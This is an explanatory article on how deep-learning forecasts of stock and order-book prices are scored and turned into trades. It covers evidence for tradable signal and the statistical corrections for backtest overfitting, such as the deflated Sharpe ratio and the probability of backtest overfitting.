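# Evaluating deep-learning forecasts of financial prices: test errors, class imbalance and trading profit

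## What the networks forecast and how forecasts are scored

Deep-learning price forecasting uses neural networks to predict how the price of a share, a stock index, a currency or another asset will move. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Researchers feed it past examples, each paired with the right answer (the label), and a training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the outputs match the labels more often. Published scores can be high. In *TensorLOB*, Gu and Mandic (2026) retrained a well-known network on a standard set of stock-exchange data, and it picked the right one of three answers (up, down, little change) 80.4% of the time. How useful such a score is to a trader depends on what the network forecast, how the researchers scored it and what happens between a forecast and a trade.

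### Returns, and why they are mostly noise

The return on an asset is the percentage change in its price over a stated period. A share that goes from $50.00 to $50.50 in a day has a daily return of 1%. The horizon is how far ahead the network forecasts, which may be a month, a day or a fraction of a second.

Careful studies mostly forecast returns, or just their direction, rather than price levels. *Forecast Accuracy Is Not Trading Profit* (Chang and Lyu, 2026) explains that price levels drift over the years, while returns keep roughly the same average and variability and are comparable from one share to the next. Price forecasts can also easily look accurate. *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction* (Chen, 2026) forecasts the closing price of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, from that morning's opening price and the prices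 of the two days before. LightGBM, a tree-based model, missed the close by only 1.275% on average, but it was right about the direction of the move 52.82% of the time, compared with 52.57% for a rule that always answered "up".

The direction of a price is hard to forecast because traders compete. If a trader finds a pattern that reliably comes before a rise, the trader buys, which pushes the price up, and has reason to keep buying until the price reaches the level implied by the pattern. Israel, Kelly and Moskowitz (2020) argue in *Can Machines "Learn" Finance?* that informed traders therefore use up their own information, leaving only unexpected news to move the price, which is noise to a forecaster. This is the efficient-market hypothesis, associated above all with Eugene Fama, which holds that prices already reflect the available information. It cannot hold perfectly, since nobody would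 pay to gather information that earned nothing. Risk, trading costs or the law may also stop traders from using all they know. A little predictability can therefore survive, but the argument gives no exact figure for how much.

Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2018), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, forecast the monthly returns of individual stocks from more than 900 predictors. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, their tree-based and neural-network models explained about 0.33% to 0.40% of the variation in returns. For next-day returns, the best of the eight models that Chang and Lyu compared had an average correlation of 0.0106 between forecast and outcome, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. Forecasts this weak may still be useful, because a trader can spread a slight edge over hundreds of shares, but a small mistake in testing can be larger than the edge itself.

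### Two forecasting tasks

The slower task is to forecast the return or direction of a stock or an index over the next day or month. Chang and Lyu's networks, for example, forecast a share's next-day return from six inputs, including its latest return, the change in trading volume and the return of the S&P 500. Data are scarce for this task because a year has only about 250 trading days. Israel and colleagues point out that researchers cannot run experiments to produce more returns, so they have to wait for new ones.

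The faster task uses the limit order book, the exchange's list of waiting buy and sell orders at each price. A limit order names a price and waits in the book until someone accepts it, while a market order trades at once against the best waiting order. If the highest waiting buy order (the best bid) is at $10.00 and the lowest waiting sell order (the best ask) is at $10.02, the mid-price is their average, $10.01, and the spread is the difference, two cents. Traders usually can't trade at the mid-price. Someone using market orders buys at $10.02 and sells at $10.00, losing the spread even if the mid-price never moves. *Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting* (Briola, Bartolucci and Aste, 2024) reports average spreads in 2019 of 1.9 cents on Apple shares at about $209 and 1.05 cents on Bank of America shares at about $29, or roughly 0.9 and 3.6 basis points (hundredths of a percent).

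The networks usually forecast whether the mid-price will go up, go down or stay about where it is (the "stable" label) over the horizon, given the recent history of the order book. A typical input is the last 100 states of the book, each with 40 numbers, which are the price and volume at ten levels on either side. The output is a probability for each of the three labels, as Prata, Masi and colleagues (2023) describe the task in *LOB-Based Deep Learning Models for Stock Price Trend Prediction*. Much of the literature relies on one public dataset, FI-2010, which is a small and old sample for ranking so many networks. It covers five Finnish companies over ten trading days in June 2010. Gu and Mandic still used it in November 2026, with seven days for development and three for the test.

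Order-book horizons are measured in events instead of seconds, so "ten steps ahead" is a different task from one paper or market to another, which makes papers hard to compare. Schaurecker, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Event History Over Scale*, sample the book after every tenth change and forecast ten or more samples ahead. Their shortest horizon lasts about half a second for Apple, five seconds for Bank of America and two minutes on a European electricity market. Briola and colleagues count single updates, and for Apple, ten updates took less than a second 92% of the time.

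The networks themselves come mostly in these kinds:

- A recurrent network, usually an LSTM (long short-term memory), takes in a sequence one step at a time while updating a running memory, and gives out that memory as a summary.
- A convolutional network takes in a grid of numbers, slides small filters across it, and gives out a map of how strongly each filter's pattern appears at each place.
- A transformer takes in a whole sequence at once, works out how much each element should count towards every other, and gives out a new version of each element mixed in those proportions.

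A final layer turns any of these outputs into a forecast return or a set of probabilities. Designers also combine types of network. *DeepLOB*, by Zhang, Zohren and Roberts, describes the network of the same name that Gu and Mandic retrained. The network runs convolutional filters over the price levels of the order book and passes the result to an LSTM, which follows it through time.

### Scoring the forecasts

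A confusion matrix counts the test examples by their true label and their predicted label. Here is an invented one for 100 order-book examples.

| | Predicted down | Predicted stable | Predicted up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly down** | 10 | 8 | 2 | 20 |
| **Truly stable** | 6 | 48 | 6 | 60 |
| **Truly up** | 2 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 18 | 64 | 18 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of examples predicted correctly. The correct predictions lie on the diagonal and total 10 + 48 + 10 = 68, so accuracy is 68%.

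Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so the rare labels count as much as the common one. A label's F1 is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall. For "up", precision is the share of "up" predictions that were right (10 of 18, or 0.556) and recall is the share of actual rises that the network predicted (10 of 20, or 0.5), so F1 is 2 × 0.556 × 0.5 / (0.556 + 0.5) = 0.526. "Down" has the same scores. For "stable", precision is 48/64 = 0.75 and recall is 48/60 = 0.8, which gives an F1 of 0.774. The average of the three F1 scores is 0.609.

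The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, and guessing scores zero. With *s* examples, *c* of them right, and *t* and *p* the number of true and predicted cases of each label, it is

MCC = (c·s − Σ p·t) / √[(s² − Σ p²)(s² − Σ t²)]

where each sum runs over the three labels. The top line is 68 × 100 − (18 × 20 + 64 × 60 + 18 × 20) = 6,800 − 4,560 = 2,240. The bottom line is √(5,256 × 5,600), about 5,425. The MCC is therefore 0.41. The 4,560 has a simple meaning: someone who handed out the same 18, 64 and 18 predictions at random would expect 45.6 right answers in the hundred, and the MCC rewards only what lies above that.

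A network that answered "stable" every time would still have 60% accuracy on these examples, with a macro F1 of 0.25 and an MCC of zero, so any accuracy figure has to be reported with the class balance (the share of examples carrying each label). The invented matrix also gives higher scores than most real ones. At a horizon of ten updates, Briola and colleagues measured an average MCC for DeepLOB of 0.29 on shares whose spread is close to one cent, the smallest the exchange allows, and 0.11 on shares with spreads of about three cents or more. Scores also drop as the horizon grows. The best macro F1 that Schaurecker and colleagues report for Apple falls from 0.667 at their shortest horizon to 0.400 at the longest.

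None of these scores measures how much money a mistake costs. Someone trading on the matrix above would act only on the 36 "up" and "down" predictions. The price would move in the predicted direction in 20 of those trades, a hit rate of 56%. In another 12, the trader would pay trading costs although the price hardly moved, and in the remaining 4 the price would move the wrong way.

### From a forecast to a trade

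*When Alpha Disappears* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out each step between a forecast and a profit for daily data. After Monday's close, a network scores each of 439 large US companies, and the ranking of the scores is the signal. The trading rule turns the signal into a position by putting equal amounts into the top tenth and nothing into the others, so a $1 million fund puts about $23,000 into each of 44 shares. The rule buys at Tuesday's opening price, which is the fill. Suppose one of the shares opens at $50.00 on Tuesday and $50.20 on Wednesday, a return of 0.40%. If the rule sells at Wednesday's open, and buying and selling cost five basis points each, 0.30% is left.

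Other trading rules are just as common. Chang and Lyu buy the ten shares with the highest forecasts out of fifty and sell short the ten with the lowest (selling borrowed shares to profit if the price falls). They change the portfolio only when all ten top forecasts are positive and all ten bottom ones are negative. *From Prediction to Action* (2026) turns each forecast into 1 for buy, −1 for sell or 0 for no trade. *A decomposition-integration framework coupling singular spectrum analysis with a volatility-adaptive LSTM* (2026) buys whenever the predicted price is above the previous close. It leaves out trading costs, so its returns are the most the rule could have earned.

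The Sharpe ratio summarizes a series of such returns. It is the average return above the risk-free rate (what a safe asset such as a short-term government bill pays), divided by the standard deviation of the returns. A strategy that earns 0.04% a day above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 1%, has a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.04. Multiplying this by the square root of the 252 trading days in a year, about 15.9, gives a yearly ratio of 0.63. This conversion works because, if the days are independent, the average grows in proportion to the number of days and the standard deviation in proportion to its square root. Some papers report daily ratios, which are about sixteen times smaller. A yearly ratio of 0.63 is realistic. With no information from the future in the test, and costs of five basis points, the models in the *When Alpha Disappears* benchmark ranged from −0.20 to 0.79 on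 US shares and from −0.01 to 0.93 on Chinese ones. Such a ratio is also hard to distinguish from luck, since a strategy whose true yearly ratio is 0.63 needs about ten years of returns before the estimate is two standard errors above zero.

All these figures come from backtests, which simulate a trading rule on past data. The usual safeguard is the walk-forward test, in which researchers train on one period, test on the next, then move the dates forward and repeat. Chang and Lyu train their networks on data from 2004 to the end of 2020, use 2021 as a validation year to choose between versions of a network, and trade on the forecasts for 2022. In the second round they train on data to the end of 2021, validate on 2022 and trade in 2023. In the third they trade in 2024. Simply holding the same shares lost about 10% in 2022 and gained about 11% in 2023, so the test can expose a rule that works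 only in a falling market. Chen moves forward one day at a time and refits the models for each of the last 800 days. Even when the dates are in the right order, a test can still be affected by leakage, the use of information that was not available when the decision had to be made.

Researchers who agree on these definitions still disagree about the results. Some think the networks find signal worth trading. Zhang, Zohren and Roberts report that DeepLOB's accuracy was stable across a variety of London Stock Exchange shares, on data outside its training sample. Others think good results come mostly from searching over many models. Israel and colleagues note that picking the models that perform best on the data used to fit them leads mechanically to poor results on new data. Briola and colleagues argue that accuracy is the wrong measure, because strong forecasts in their experiments did not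 necessarily give tradable signals. These views differ on how accurate a constant guess would have been, how large a move must be to count as "up" or "down", whether information from the future got into the test, whether the gains exceed trading costs, and whether the results hold on new data.

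## The case that neural networks find signal worth trading

People who think neural networks find tradable signal accept that returns are mostly noise, but hold that the small predictable part follows nonlinear patterns that a network can learn and a simple formula misses. One share has too short a history for this, so they train a single network on hundreds or thousands of shares, assuming that a pattern works in much the same way in all of them. A trader then uses this slight edge in so many trades that most of the luck averages out. Even a sceptical paper, *Real Time ML* (2024), describes the conclusions of earlier studies as "remarkably similar": machine learning beats traditional models at predicting which shares will do better than others.

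Much of the case rests on three works, which forecast returns over a month, a day and a few seconds.

### Nonlinear patterns in monthly returns

The best evidence for nonlinearity comes from Gu and colleagues' 2020 paper in the *Review of Financial Studies*. They used monthly returns on almost 30,000 US shares from 1957 to 2016. Their models had 920 inputs (94 + 94 × 8 + 74): 94 characteristics of each share, such as its size, recent return and volatility; the product of each characteristic with eight measures of the economy, such as the Treasury-bill rate; and 74 industry indicators. They trained on 1957–1974, chose settings on 1975–1986 and tested on 1987–2016, refitting the models every year. They delayed quarterly accounts by at least four months and annual accounts by at least six, so that no model could use figures before companies had published them.

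They then compared increasingly flexible methods. The Sharpe ratios below are for a strategy that each month buys the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and sells short the tenth with the lowest, weighting each share by the company's market value.

| Method | Variation in returns explained | Yearly Sharpe ratio before costs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, all 920 inputs | −3.46% | not reported |
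| Linear regression, three inputs | 0.16% | 0.61 |
| Linear regression on a few blends of the inputs | 0.26% | 0.88 |
| A separate curve for each input | 0.19% | 0.76 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.33% | 0.98 |
| Neural network, three layers | 0.40% | 1.20 |
| Neural network, four layers | 0.39% | 1.35 |

A negative figure means that the forecasts were worse than predicting zero for every share. Fitting a curve to each input did no better than the best linear methods. Trees and networks did better than both because they can combine inputs. Suppose a sharp fall in price tends to reverse in a volatile share and continue in a calm one. A linear model, or one that fits a separate curve to each input, has to treat the fall the same way in both cases. Gu and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data. Trees and networks won when the data included such interactions,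 but lost to linear methods when it didn't. Adding layers beyond three didn't help, which Gu and colleagues attributed to the small amount of data and the weak signal.

The three-layer network explained more of the variation among the 1,000 largest companies (0.70%) than across all shares, so the signal did not come only from tiny companies that are hard to trade. Its forecasts for individual shares could also be added up into a usable forecast of the S&P 500. An investor who used that forecast to move in and out of the index would have had a Sharpe ratio of 0.77, against 0.51 for holding the index throughout.

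The four-layer network's portfolio earned an average of 2.26% a month before trading costs, and 1.76% after adjusting for its exposure to well-known sources of return, such as company size and momentum (the tendency of past winners to keep winning). The networks' turnover was 110% to 130% a month, and the short side earned almost nothing after 2000. The Sharpe ratio rises to 2.45 if every stock has equal weight, but falls to 1.69 if the smallest companies are then excluded. Evidence about trading costs and the years after 2016 could therefore weaken the result most.

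### A small edge every day

Fischer and Krauss (2018), in *Deep learning with long short-term memory networks for financial market predictions*, tested the argument on daily data for S&P 500 companies. They reconstructed the index's membership month by month, which kept companies that later failed or left the index in the data. In each of 23 rounds, they trained on 750 trading days, about three years, and traded on the next 250. The trading periods run from December 1992 to October 2015.

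Their LSTM was small, with 25 units, and its only input was a share's last 240 daily returns. It predicted whether the share's next-day return would be above or below the median of all the shares. Half the examples fall on each side of the median, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Pooling the shares gave the network about 255,000 training examples in each round, compared with about 510 from a single company.

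Each day the rule ranked the shares by the forecast probability of beating the median, bought the top ten, sold short the bottom ten and held them for a day. Of the 115,000 positions, 54.3% were on the right side of the median. The edge sat at the ends of the ranking: with 50 shares on each side accuracy fell to 52.7%, and with 200 the return before costs fell from 0.46% a day to 0.10%. Fischer and Krauss ran three other models on the same task:

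| Model | Daily return before costs | Daily return after costs | Yearly Sharpe ratio before costs | Yearly Sharpe ratio after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.46% | 0.26% | 5.83 | 2.34 |
| Random forest | 0.43% | 0.23% | 5.00 | 1.87 |
| Ordinary deep network | 0.32% | 0.12% | 2.43 | 0.52 |
| Logistic regression (a linear model) | 0.26% | 0.06% | 1.70 | 0.10 |

They charged five basis points for every purchase or sale. The rule opens and closes both sides of the portfolio every day, so it incurs four charges a day, or 0.20%, which is more than two-fifths of the LSTM's return. To check whether luck could explain the result, they also drew 100,000 random sequences of portfolios, the best of which earned 0.05% a day before costs.

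Fischer and Krauss's LSTM had mostly found short-term reversal, a pattern economists had described by 1990. The ten shares it picked to buy had fallen by about 4% on average over the previous five days, and the ten it picked to sell short had risen by about 4.5%. Fischer and Krauss also tested a simple rule that buys the ten biggest losers of the past five days and sells short the ten biggest winners. The rule earned 0.23% a day before costs and 0.03% after, and it accounted for a little over half of the variance in the LSTM's returns. The case for networks rests on the return that the rule doesn't explain, which was 0.31% a day before costs and 0.11% after.

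The profits did not last. With an average of $1 invested each day, the LSTM made more than $11 after costs by the end of 2000 and about $4 from 2001 to 2009. From 2010 to October 2015 it roughly broke even, while the random forest lost more than $1. Fischer and Krauss think that other traders adopted similar strategies. They point out that LSTMs date from 1997 but became practical only in the late 2000s, when they could be trained on graphics chips. That may explain why competition had not already eliminated the profits, but it also means that nobody could have made those profits in the backtest's best years.

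The simulation also assumes that a trader can know a day's closing price before placing an order to buy at that price. That close is the network's last input, and the rule's return runs from it to the next day's close.

Döbelt (2026), in *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series*, repeated Fischer and Krauss's experiment with test years from 1998 to 2024. Döbelt shortened the input to 60 days, partly because the original design let training and test inputs overlap, a form of leakage, and charged only two basis points per purchase or sale because large investors trade big US shares cheaply. The accuracy was broadly similar to the original, but the returns were not. Over the whole period, the plain LSTM had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.39 and the random forest 0.53, and after costs both earned less on average than holding the market. A version that also learned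 a representation of each company's industry reached 0.69, which is significantly better than the plain LSTM but not significantly better than the random forest or the market. All the models had Sharpe ratios above 4 in the early years, but after 2008 only 2020 was a strong year. The pattern Fischer and Krauss found was therefore present in the data, but it had mostly disappeared before it was published.

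### One network for many order books

DeepLOB takes pooling further. Zhang and colleagues wanted a network that learned general features of how order books move, so that it would also work on shares it had never met. Its input is the usual grid of 100 order-book states by 40 numbers. The calculation goes in steps:

1. Small filters combine the price and the volume on each side of each level, which halves the 40 columns to 20.
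2. More filters combine the buying and selling sides of each level, which leaves ten columns.
3. A wide filter merges the ten levels into one. Between these steps, other filters combine four successive states at a time.
4. A block called an Inception Module runs filters of different lengths side by side, to pick up patterns that last for different times.
5. An LSTM with 64 units goes through the resulting sequence, and a last layer turns its output into probabilities for up, stable and down.

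Zhang and colleagues designed the second step to form the micro-price, which traders already use. It is an average of the best bid and the best ask, with the ask weighted by the buyers' share of the waiting volume. Suppose buyers want 900 shares at $10.00 and sellers offer 100 at $10.02. The weight on the ask is 900/1,000, so the micro-price is 0.9 × 10.02 + 0.1 × 10.00 = $10.018, above the mid-price of $10.01. Because buyers want more shares than sellers are offering, the next move is more likely to be up. The whole network has about 60,000 parameters and takes about a quarter of a millisecond per forecast.

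On FI-2010, with seven days for training and three for testing, DeepLOB's accuracy was 84.47% at a horizon of ten events, 74.85% at twenty and 80.51% at fifty. The strongest earlier network was about as accurate, at 84.70%, 73.74% and 79.87%. The F1 scores differ more, at 83.40% against 77.63% for ten events, but they were probably averaged differently. DeepLOB's recall equals its accuracy in every row, which happens when the average weights each label by its frequency. The earlier network's recall does not, which fits a macro average. Weighting by frequency makes a network look better when one label dominates the dataset.

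Zhang and colleagues thought ten days too short to prove anything. Their better test used every order-book update in 2017, more than 134 million, for five heavily traded London shares (Lloyds, Barclays, Tesco, BT and Vodafone). They trained one network on the first six months, tuned it on the next three and tested it on the last three. The labels compare the average mid-price over the last *k* updates with the average over the next *k*, which makes them steadier than raw price changes. Accuracy was 70.17% for 20 updates, 63.93% for 50 and 61.52% for 100. Updates came 0.19 seconds apart on average, so those horizons last roughly 4, 10 and 19 seconds.

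In their confusion matrix for the shortest horizon, "stable" was the most common label, with 38% of the examples, so 70% accuracy is far above a constant guess. When the network forecast a rise or a fall, the label agreed 72% of the time, was "stable" 21% of the time and was the opposite direction only 8% of the time. On five other London shares not used in training, accuracy at the three horizons was 68.62%, 63.44% and 61.46%, nearly the same as on the original five. I find this the most persuasive result for the view, since a network that had memorised patterns specific to five shares should have done much worse on five others. However, the new shares were also large, London-listed and from the same three months, so the test is weak evidence about other markets or later years. Zhang and Zohren (2021), in *Multi-Horizon Forecasting for Limit Order Books*, used data from 2018 and set up a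 transfer test on 20 further London shares. Their networks forecast several horizons in sequence and did better than earlier ones at the longer horizons.

The trading simulation is much weaker evidence. When the network forecast a rise, the rule bought one share five updates later and held it until the network forecast a fall, ignoring "stable" forecasts in between. It sold short in the same way and closed every position by the end of the day. The rule made steady profits on all ten shares, and more at the longer horizons, where accuracy was lower. But the simulation executed every trade at the mid-price and charged no fees. The scale on the chart of average profit per trade runs to about 0.03 pence, so a trader paying a wider spread than that on each round trip would have lost money.

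Zhang and colleagues defend their use of the mid-price by citing market makers, firms that make money by posting limit orders to both buy and sell. Such a firm can buy with a limit order at the bid and later sell with a market order, also at the bid. If the spread stays the same, its profit is the change in the mid-price. This defence is partly fair, but a limit order to buy fills only when somebody chooses to sell to it, which is often just before the price drops. They also say that better timing and larger positions on stronger signals should cover fees, but they did not test this. They present the simulation as a way to compare models, and it is reasonable to judge it on that basis.

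### Newer results

Recent work on monthly returns mostly extends the findings of Gu and colleagues and now includes trading costs. In *Conditional Asset Pricing Transformer* (2026), a transformer's portfolios had higher Sharpe ratios than those of another deep network and a linear factor model at every setting tried, after a charge of 0.2% on turnover. *Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing* (2026) compares ordinary networks with residual ones, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. All of the residual networks' significant advantages in Sharpe ratio remained at costs of 10 and 50 basis points per dollar traded, and they grew as costs rose. Part of that growth is arithmetic, because the same cost reduces the Sharpe ratio of a more volatile portfolio by less.

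For daily trading, the most favourable result after costs comes from *Evolve on the Host, Predict on the Edge* (2026), in which a program keeps breeding and selecting new network designs as data arrive. The networks' combined forecasts made money in 2022–2024 and still returned 15.6% to 18.8% when the assumed trading costs were five times as high. An LSTM and a similar recurrent network, both updated as data arrived, lost money at those higher costs. After adjustment for exposure to the market and other standard factors, the excess return was 10.0% to 11.2% a year. However, three years is a short test, and the t-statistics on that excess, 2.56 to 2.77, are not large.

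How often a network changes its positions can matter more than how good its forecasts are. *End-to-End Parametric Portfolio Policies for Cross-Asset Futures Timing* (2026) evaluates networks that choose futures positions directly. Before trading costs, a transformer had a Sharpe ratio of 0.55 and an LSTM 0.50, but the LSTM traded about eight times as much. With costs of two basis points, the ratios were 0.54 and 0.33. At ten basis points, the transformer still had about 0.50, while the LSTM had fallen to −0.38.

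The largest test of pooling, *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025; revised November 2026), applied time-series foundation models to daily returns from 94 countries and regions. These networks are trained in advance on a huge mixture of data, such as sales and weather, for use on any new series. Without further training, Amazon's Chronos reached a Sharpe ratio of 2.92 at best on US shares in 2001–2023, before costs. Further training on financial data lowered its best ratio to 0.07. Training the same kind of network from scratch on financial returns alone gave 5.42, and a small version of Google's TimesFM, trained on global returns and company characteristics, reached 7.62. Pooling therefore helped when the pooled data were financial. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) is consistent with this. It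 found that models trained in advance were good starting points, but that their improvements on a random walk, which assumes that past prices give no guide to the next move, were few and small.

The models behind those Sharpe ratios had only a tiny forecasting edge. The Chronos network trained from scratch got the direction right 51.36% of the time. CatBoost, a tree-based model, managed about 51%, and its forecasts had slightly larger squared errors than a forecast of zero, yet its Sharpe ratio was 6.39. A small edge can add up over thousands of shares ranked every day for 23 years. But trading costs can erase the profit, because the rule rebalances daily and the Chronos portfolio's 36.84% a year is about 0.15% a day. Some of the models in Rahimikia and colleagues' cost tests still made money at 20 basis points, but none did at 40.

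Tree models perform almost as well, which also weakens the claim that traders need neural networks. *Benchmarking Deep Time Series Models for Equity Portfolios* (2026) tests whether the results of fifteen designs hold up after accounting for chance, trading costs and weighting by company size, and only a few do. One transformer had a Sharpe ratio of 0.71 before costs, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 1.64. Ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, stayed profitable after costs of 20 basis points.

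The case is weakest for a single index, where there are no other assets to pool data from and a model can make only one bet at a time. In *S&P-500 vs. Nasdaq-100 price movement prediction with LSTM*, Zhang and Pinsky (2025) fed an LSTM the signs of the last ten returns and used its output to switch between the index and cash. Median accuracy was between 50% and 54.4%. One of the nine S&P 500 variants beat buying and holding, turning $100 into $434 by June 2024, compared with $379 for buying and holding. Five of the nine Nasdaq-100 variants beat buying and holding.

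Public evidence of what investment firms use is scarce, because a firm with a working signal has good reason to keep it secret. Kelly, who co-wrote the monthly study by Gu and colleagues, was also working at the investment firm AQR Capital Management when it came out. In a Risk.net podcast, *Man Group's Zohren on forecasting prices with DeepLOB*, the presenters report that several financial institutions have adopted DeepLOB, including the investment manager Man Group. Stefan Zohren, one of DeepLOB's designers, led research at Man Group on executing trades in futures and currencies. His job suggests a use for which a much weaker forecast would be enough. A fund that has already decided to buy will pay the trading costs anyway, so a forecast of the next 30 seconds is worth having even if it only helps the fund choose a slightly better moment.

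## The case that good backtests come from searching many models

Sceptics can doubt these results without finding a mistake in any of them. Someone who tests many trading rules on the same past data and reports the best one will report a good result even if none of the rules has skill, because the top score in a large group is nearly always a lucky one. Bailey, Ger and colleagues point out in *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* that a computer can easily explore millions or billions of versions of one strategy, and that the version with the best past record often does very badly on new data. Neural networks allow even more versions, since every choice of layers, inputs, training length, random starting values or trading rule makes a new one.

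### How luck grows with the number of attempts

A rule's test statistic is its average return divided by the standard error of that average. It is roughly the yearly Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, so a ratio of 1 over four years gives a statistic of 2. If a rule has no skill, its statistic behaves like a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Such a draw has a 5% chance of being above 1.96 or below −1.96, and researchers usually call a result outside those limits significant.

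Before costs, a rule that reliably loses is as useful as one that reliably wins, because a trader can do the opposite. A searcher therefore keeps the rule whose test statistic is furthest from zero, whatever its sign. If the searcher tries *K* independent rules with no skill, each rule's statistic stays within 1.96 of zero with probability 0.95, and all of them do with probability 0.95^K. The chance that at least one looks significant is therefore 1 − 0.95^K, which is 72% for 25 rules and 99.4% for 100.

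The same reasoning gives the size of the best score. The chance that all *K* scores lie within any distance *x* of zero is (2Φ(x) − 1)^K, where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal draw falls below *x*. Averaging over that distribution gives the expected best score, which is close to

E(N) = 0.423 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2.718 N))

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a score, and *N* is 2*K* because each rule can do well in either direction. With 100 rules, *N* is 200, the two scores are 2.576 and 2.905, and the expected best score is 2.77. The expected best grows slowly, roughly as √(2 ln 2K), so most of the inflation comes from the first few dozen rules tried.

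*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) checked this in simulated markets whose returns the candidate features could not predict. The ten kinds of market included some with calm and turbulent periods and some with frequent extreme days. In each, a program tried 25, 100 or 200 random features, kept the one with the best statistic on the first part of the data (in sample), and then tested it on the later part (walk-forward). Each average covers 1,000 runs, and the last two columns give the range of averages across the ten markets.

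| Features tried | Chance that one looks significant | Expected best score | Simulated best, in sample | Same feature, walk-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 72% | 2.28 | 2.25–2.29 | 0.77–0.83 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 2.77 | 2.75–2.80 | 0.78–0.84 |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 2.98 | 2.97–3.02 | 0.76–0.84 |

The walk-forward scores of about 0.8 are what features with no edge would produce. On new data the chosen feature's statistic is another random draw, and Nikolopoulos takes its absolute value. The average absolute value of a standard normal draw is √(2/π), or about 0.80. With the signs left in, the average would be about zero because gains and losses would cancel. The winners exceeded 1.96 in only about 5% of walk-forward tests, the rate expected from chance alone.

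Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) prove in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that a fairly small number of attempts is enough to produce a high backtest result, and they propose a minimum backtest length that grows with the number of attempts. Counting only rules that make money as written (so *N* is the number of rules), the formula above gives an expected best of 2.24 for 45 attempts without skill. With five years of data, dividing by √5 gives a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.0, which is better than most of the realistic figures for daily trading.

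A walk-forward test avoids selection bias only if nobody uses its result to choose anything. A researcher who runs eight networks through the same walk-forward test and puts the top result in the abstract is reporting the best of eight. A researcher who dislikes the result, changes the network and runs the test again is also reporting the best of several attempts.

### Correcting for the search

Statisticians have built several corrections. The econometrician Halbert White introduced the reality check in 2000. It asks whether the best rule beats a benchmark, such as holding the market, by more than the best of an equally large set of useless rules would:

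1. For every rule that the researcher tried, compute the daily return above the benchmark, and note the highest average.
2. Make an artificial history by drawing blocks of days at random from the real one, with repeats. Use the same days for every rule, so that similar rules stay similar.
3. In the artificial history, subtract each rule's real average from its new one. No rule now has any true edge, and whatever is left is luck. Note the highest figure.
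4. Repeat this a thousand times or so. The p-value is the share of artificial histories whose highest figure beats the real one.

The resampling in this method, called a bootstrap, accounts for overlap between rules, so a thousand near-copies don't count as a thousand attempts. But it also treats very poor rules as if they might match the benchmark, which makes the test too strict when the set includes many of them. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) notes that Hansen's 2005 version re-centres the comparison and so detects real skill more often.

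The reality check needs the daily returns of every rule tried, which outsiders rarely have. The deflated Sharpe ratio of Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, needs only the winner's returns, the number of independent attempts and the spread of their Sharpe ratios. The calculation starts with a bar, SR₀, which is the spread (a standard deviation) times E(N). It then measures how far the winner stands above the bar:

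DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃ × SR + (g₄ − 1)/4 × SR²) )

*T* is the number of days and SR is the daily Sharpe ratio. The term g₃ is the skewness of the returns, which is negative when large losses outweigh large gains. The term g₄ is their kurtosis, which rises with the number of extreme days. Both matter because the Sharpe ratio is less reliable for a strategy that earns steadily and occasionally crashes than for one with normally distributed returns.

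A strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years (1,260 days) has a daily ratio of 0.0945. If its returns are normal and it was the only attempt, the bar is zero and the DSR is 99.96%. If it was the best of 100 independent attempts without skill, their daily ratios would have a standard deviation of about 0.028, and the bar would be 0.028 × 2.53 = 0.071. The DSR would then be 79%, below the usual 95% threshold.

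That 79% is the chance that a rule whose true ratio was exactly at the bar would have scored lower than this one. It is not the chance that the rule has real skill, which also depends on what share of the rules people try have real skill. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) misreads the DSR when it treats a value of 40% as a 40% chance that the strategy's true ratio is above zero.

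In short tests, the Sharpe ratio a strategy must beat can be out of reach. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) recorded 545 trials and had 139 test days, which put the threshold for one strategy at a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized. None of its strategies came close.

Harvey and Liu instead reduce the reported Sharpe ratio. They convert it into a p-value, raise the p-value to allow for the number of tests, and convert the result back into a Sharpe ratio. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. With ten years of data and 20 tests, it lowers an annual ratio of 0.75 to 0.29, 1.0 to 0.68 and 1.5 to 1.30. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) explains that small ratios fall most because they are the most likely to be false positives. Realistic ratios for deep learning on daily prices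 are mostly below 1 after costs, so they are in the range that the adjustment reduces most.

The probability of backtest overfitting puts the selection procedure itself to the test:

1. Put the daily returns of all the strategies in a table, with a row for each day and a column for each strategy, and cut the rows into an even number of blocks, say 16.
2. Choose eight of the blocks as the in-sample half. There are 12,870 ways of doing this, and the method uses all of them.
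3. For each choice, find the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio in the chosen half, and look up its rank in the other half.
4. The probability of overfitting is the share of choices in which the winner ranks below the median in the other half.

If the winners are just lucky, the figure is around 50%. The course notes *Backtesting and Validation* recommend rejecting a strategy when it is above 5%. The method needs several strategies and compares them only with one another, so a set of strategies that all lose money can still pass if the same one consistently loses the least.

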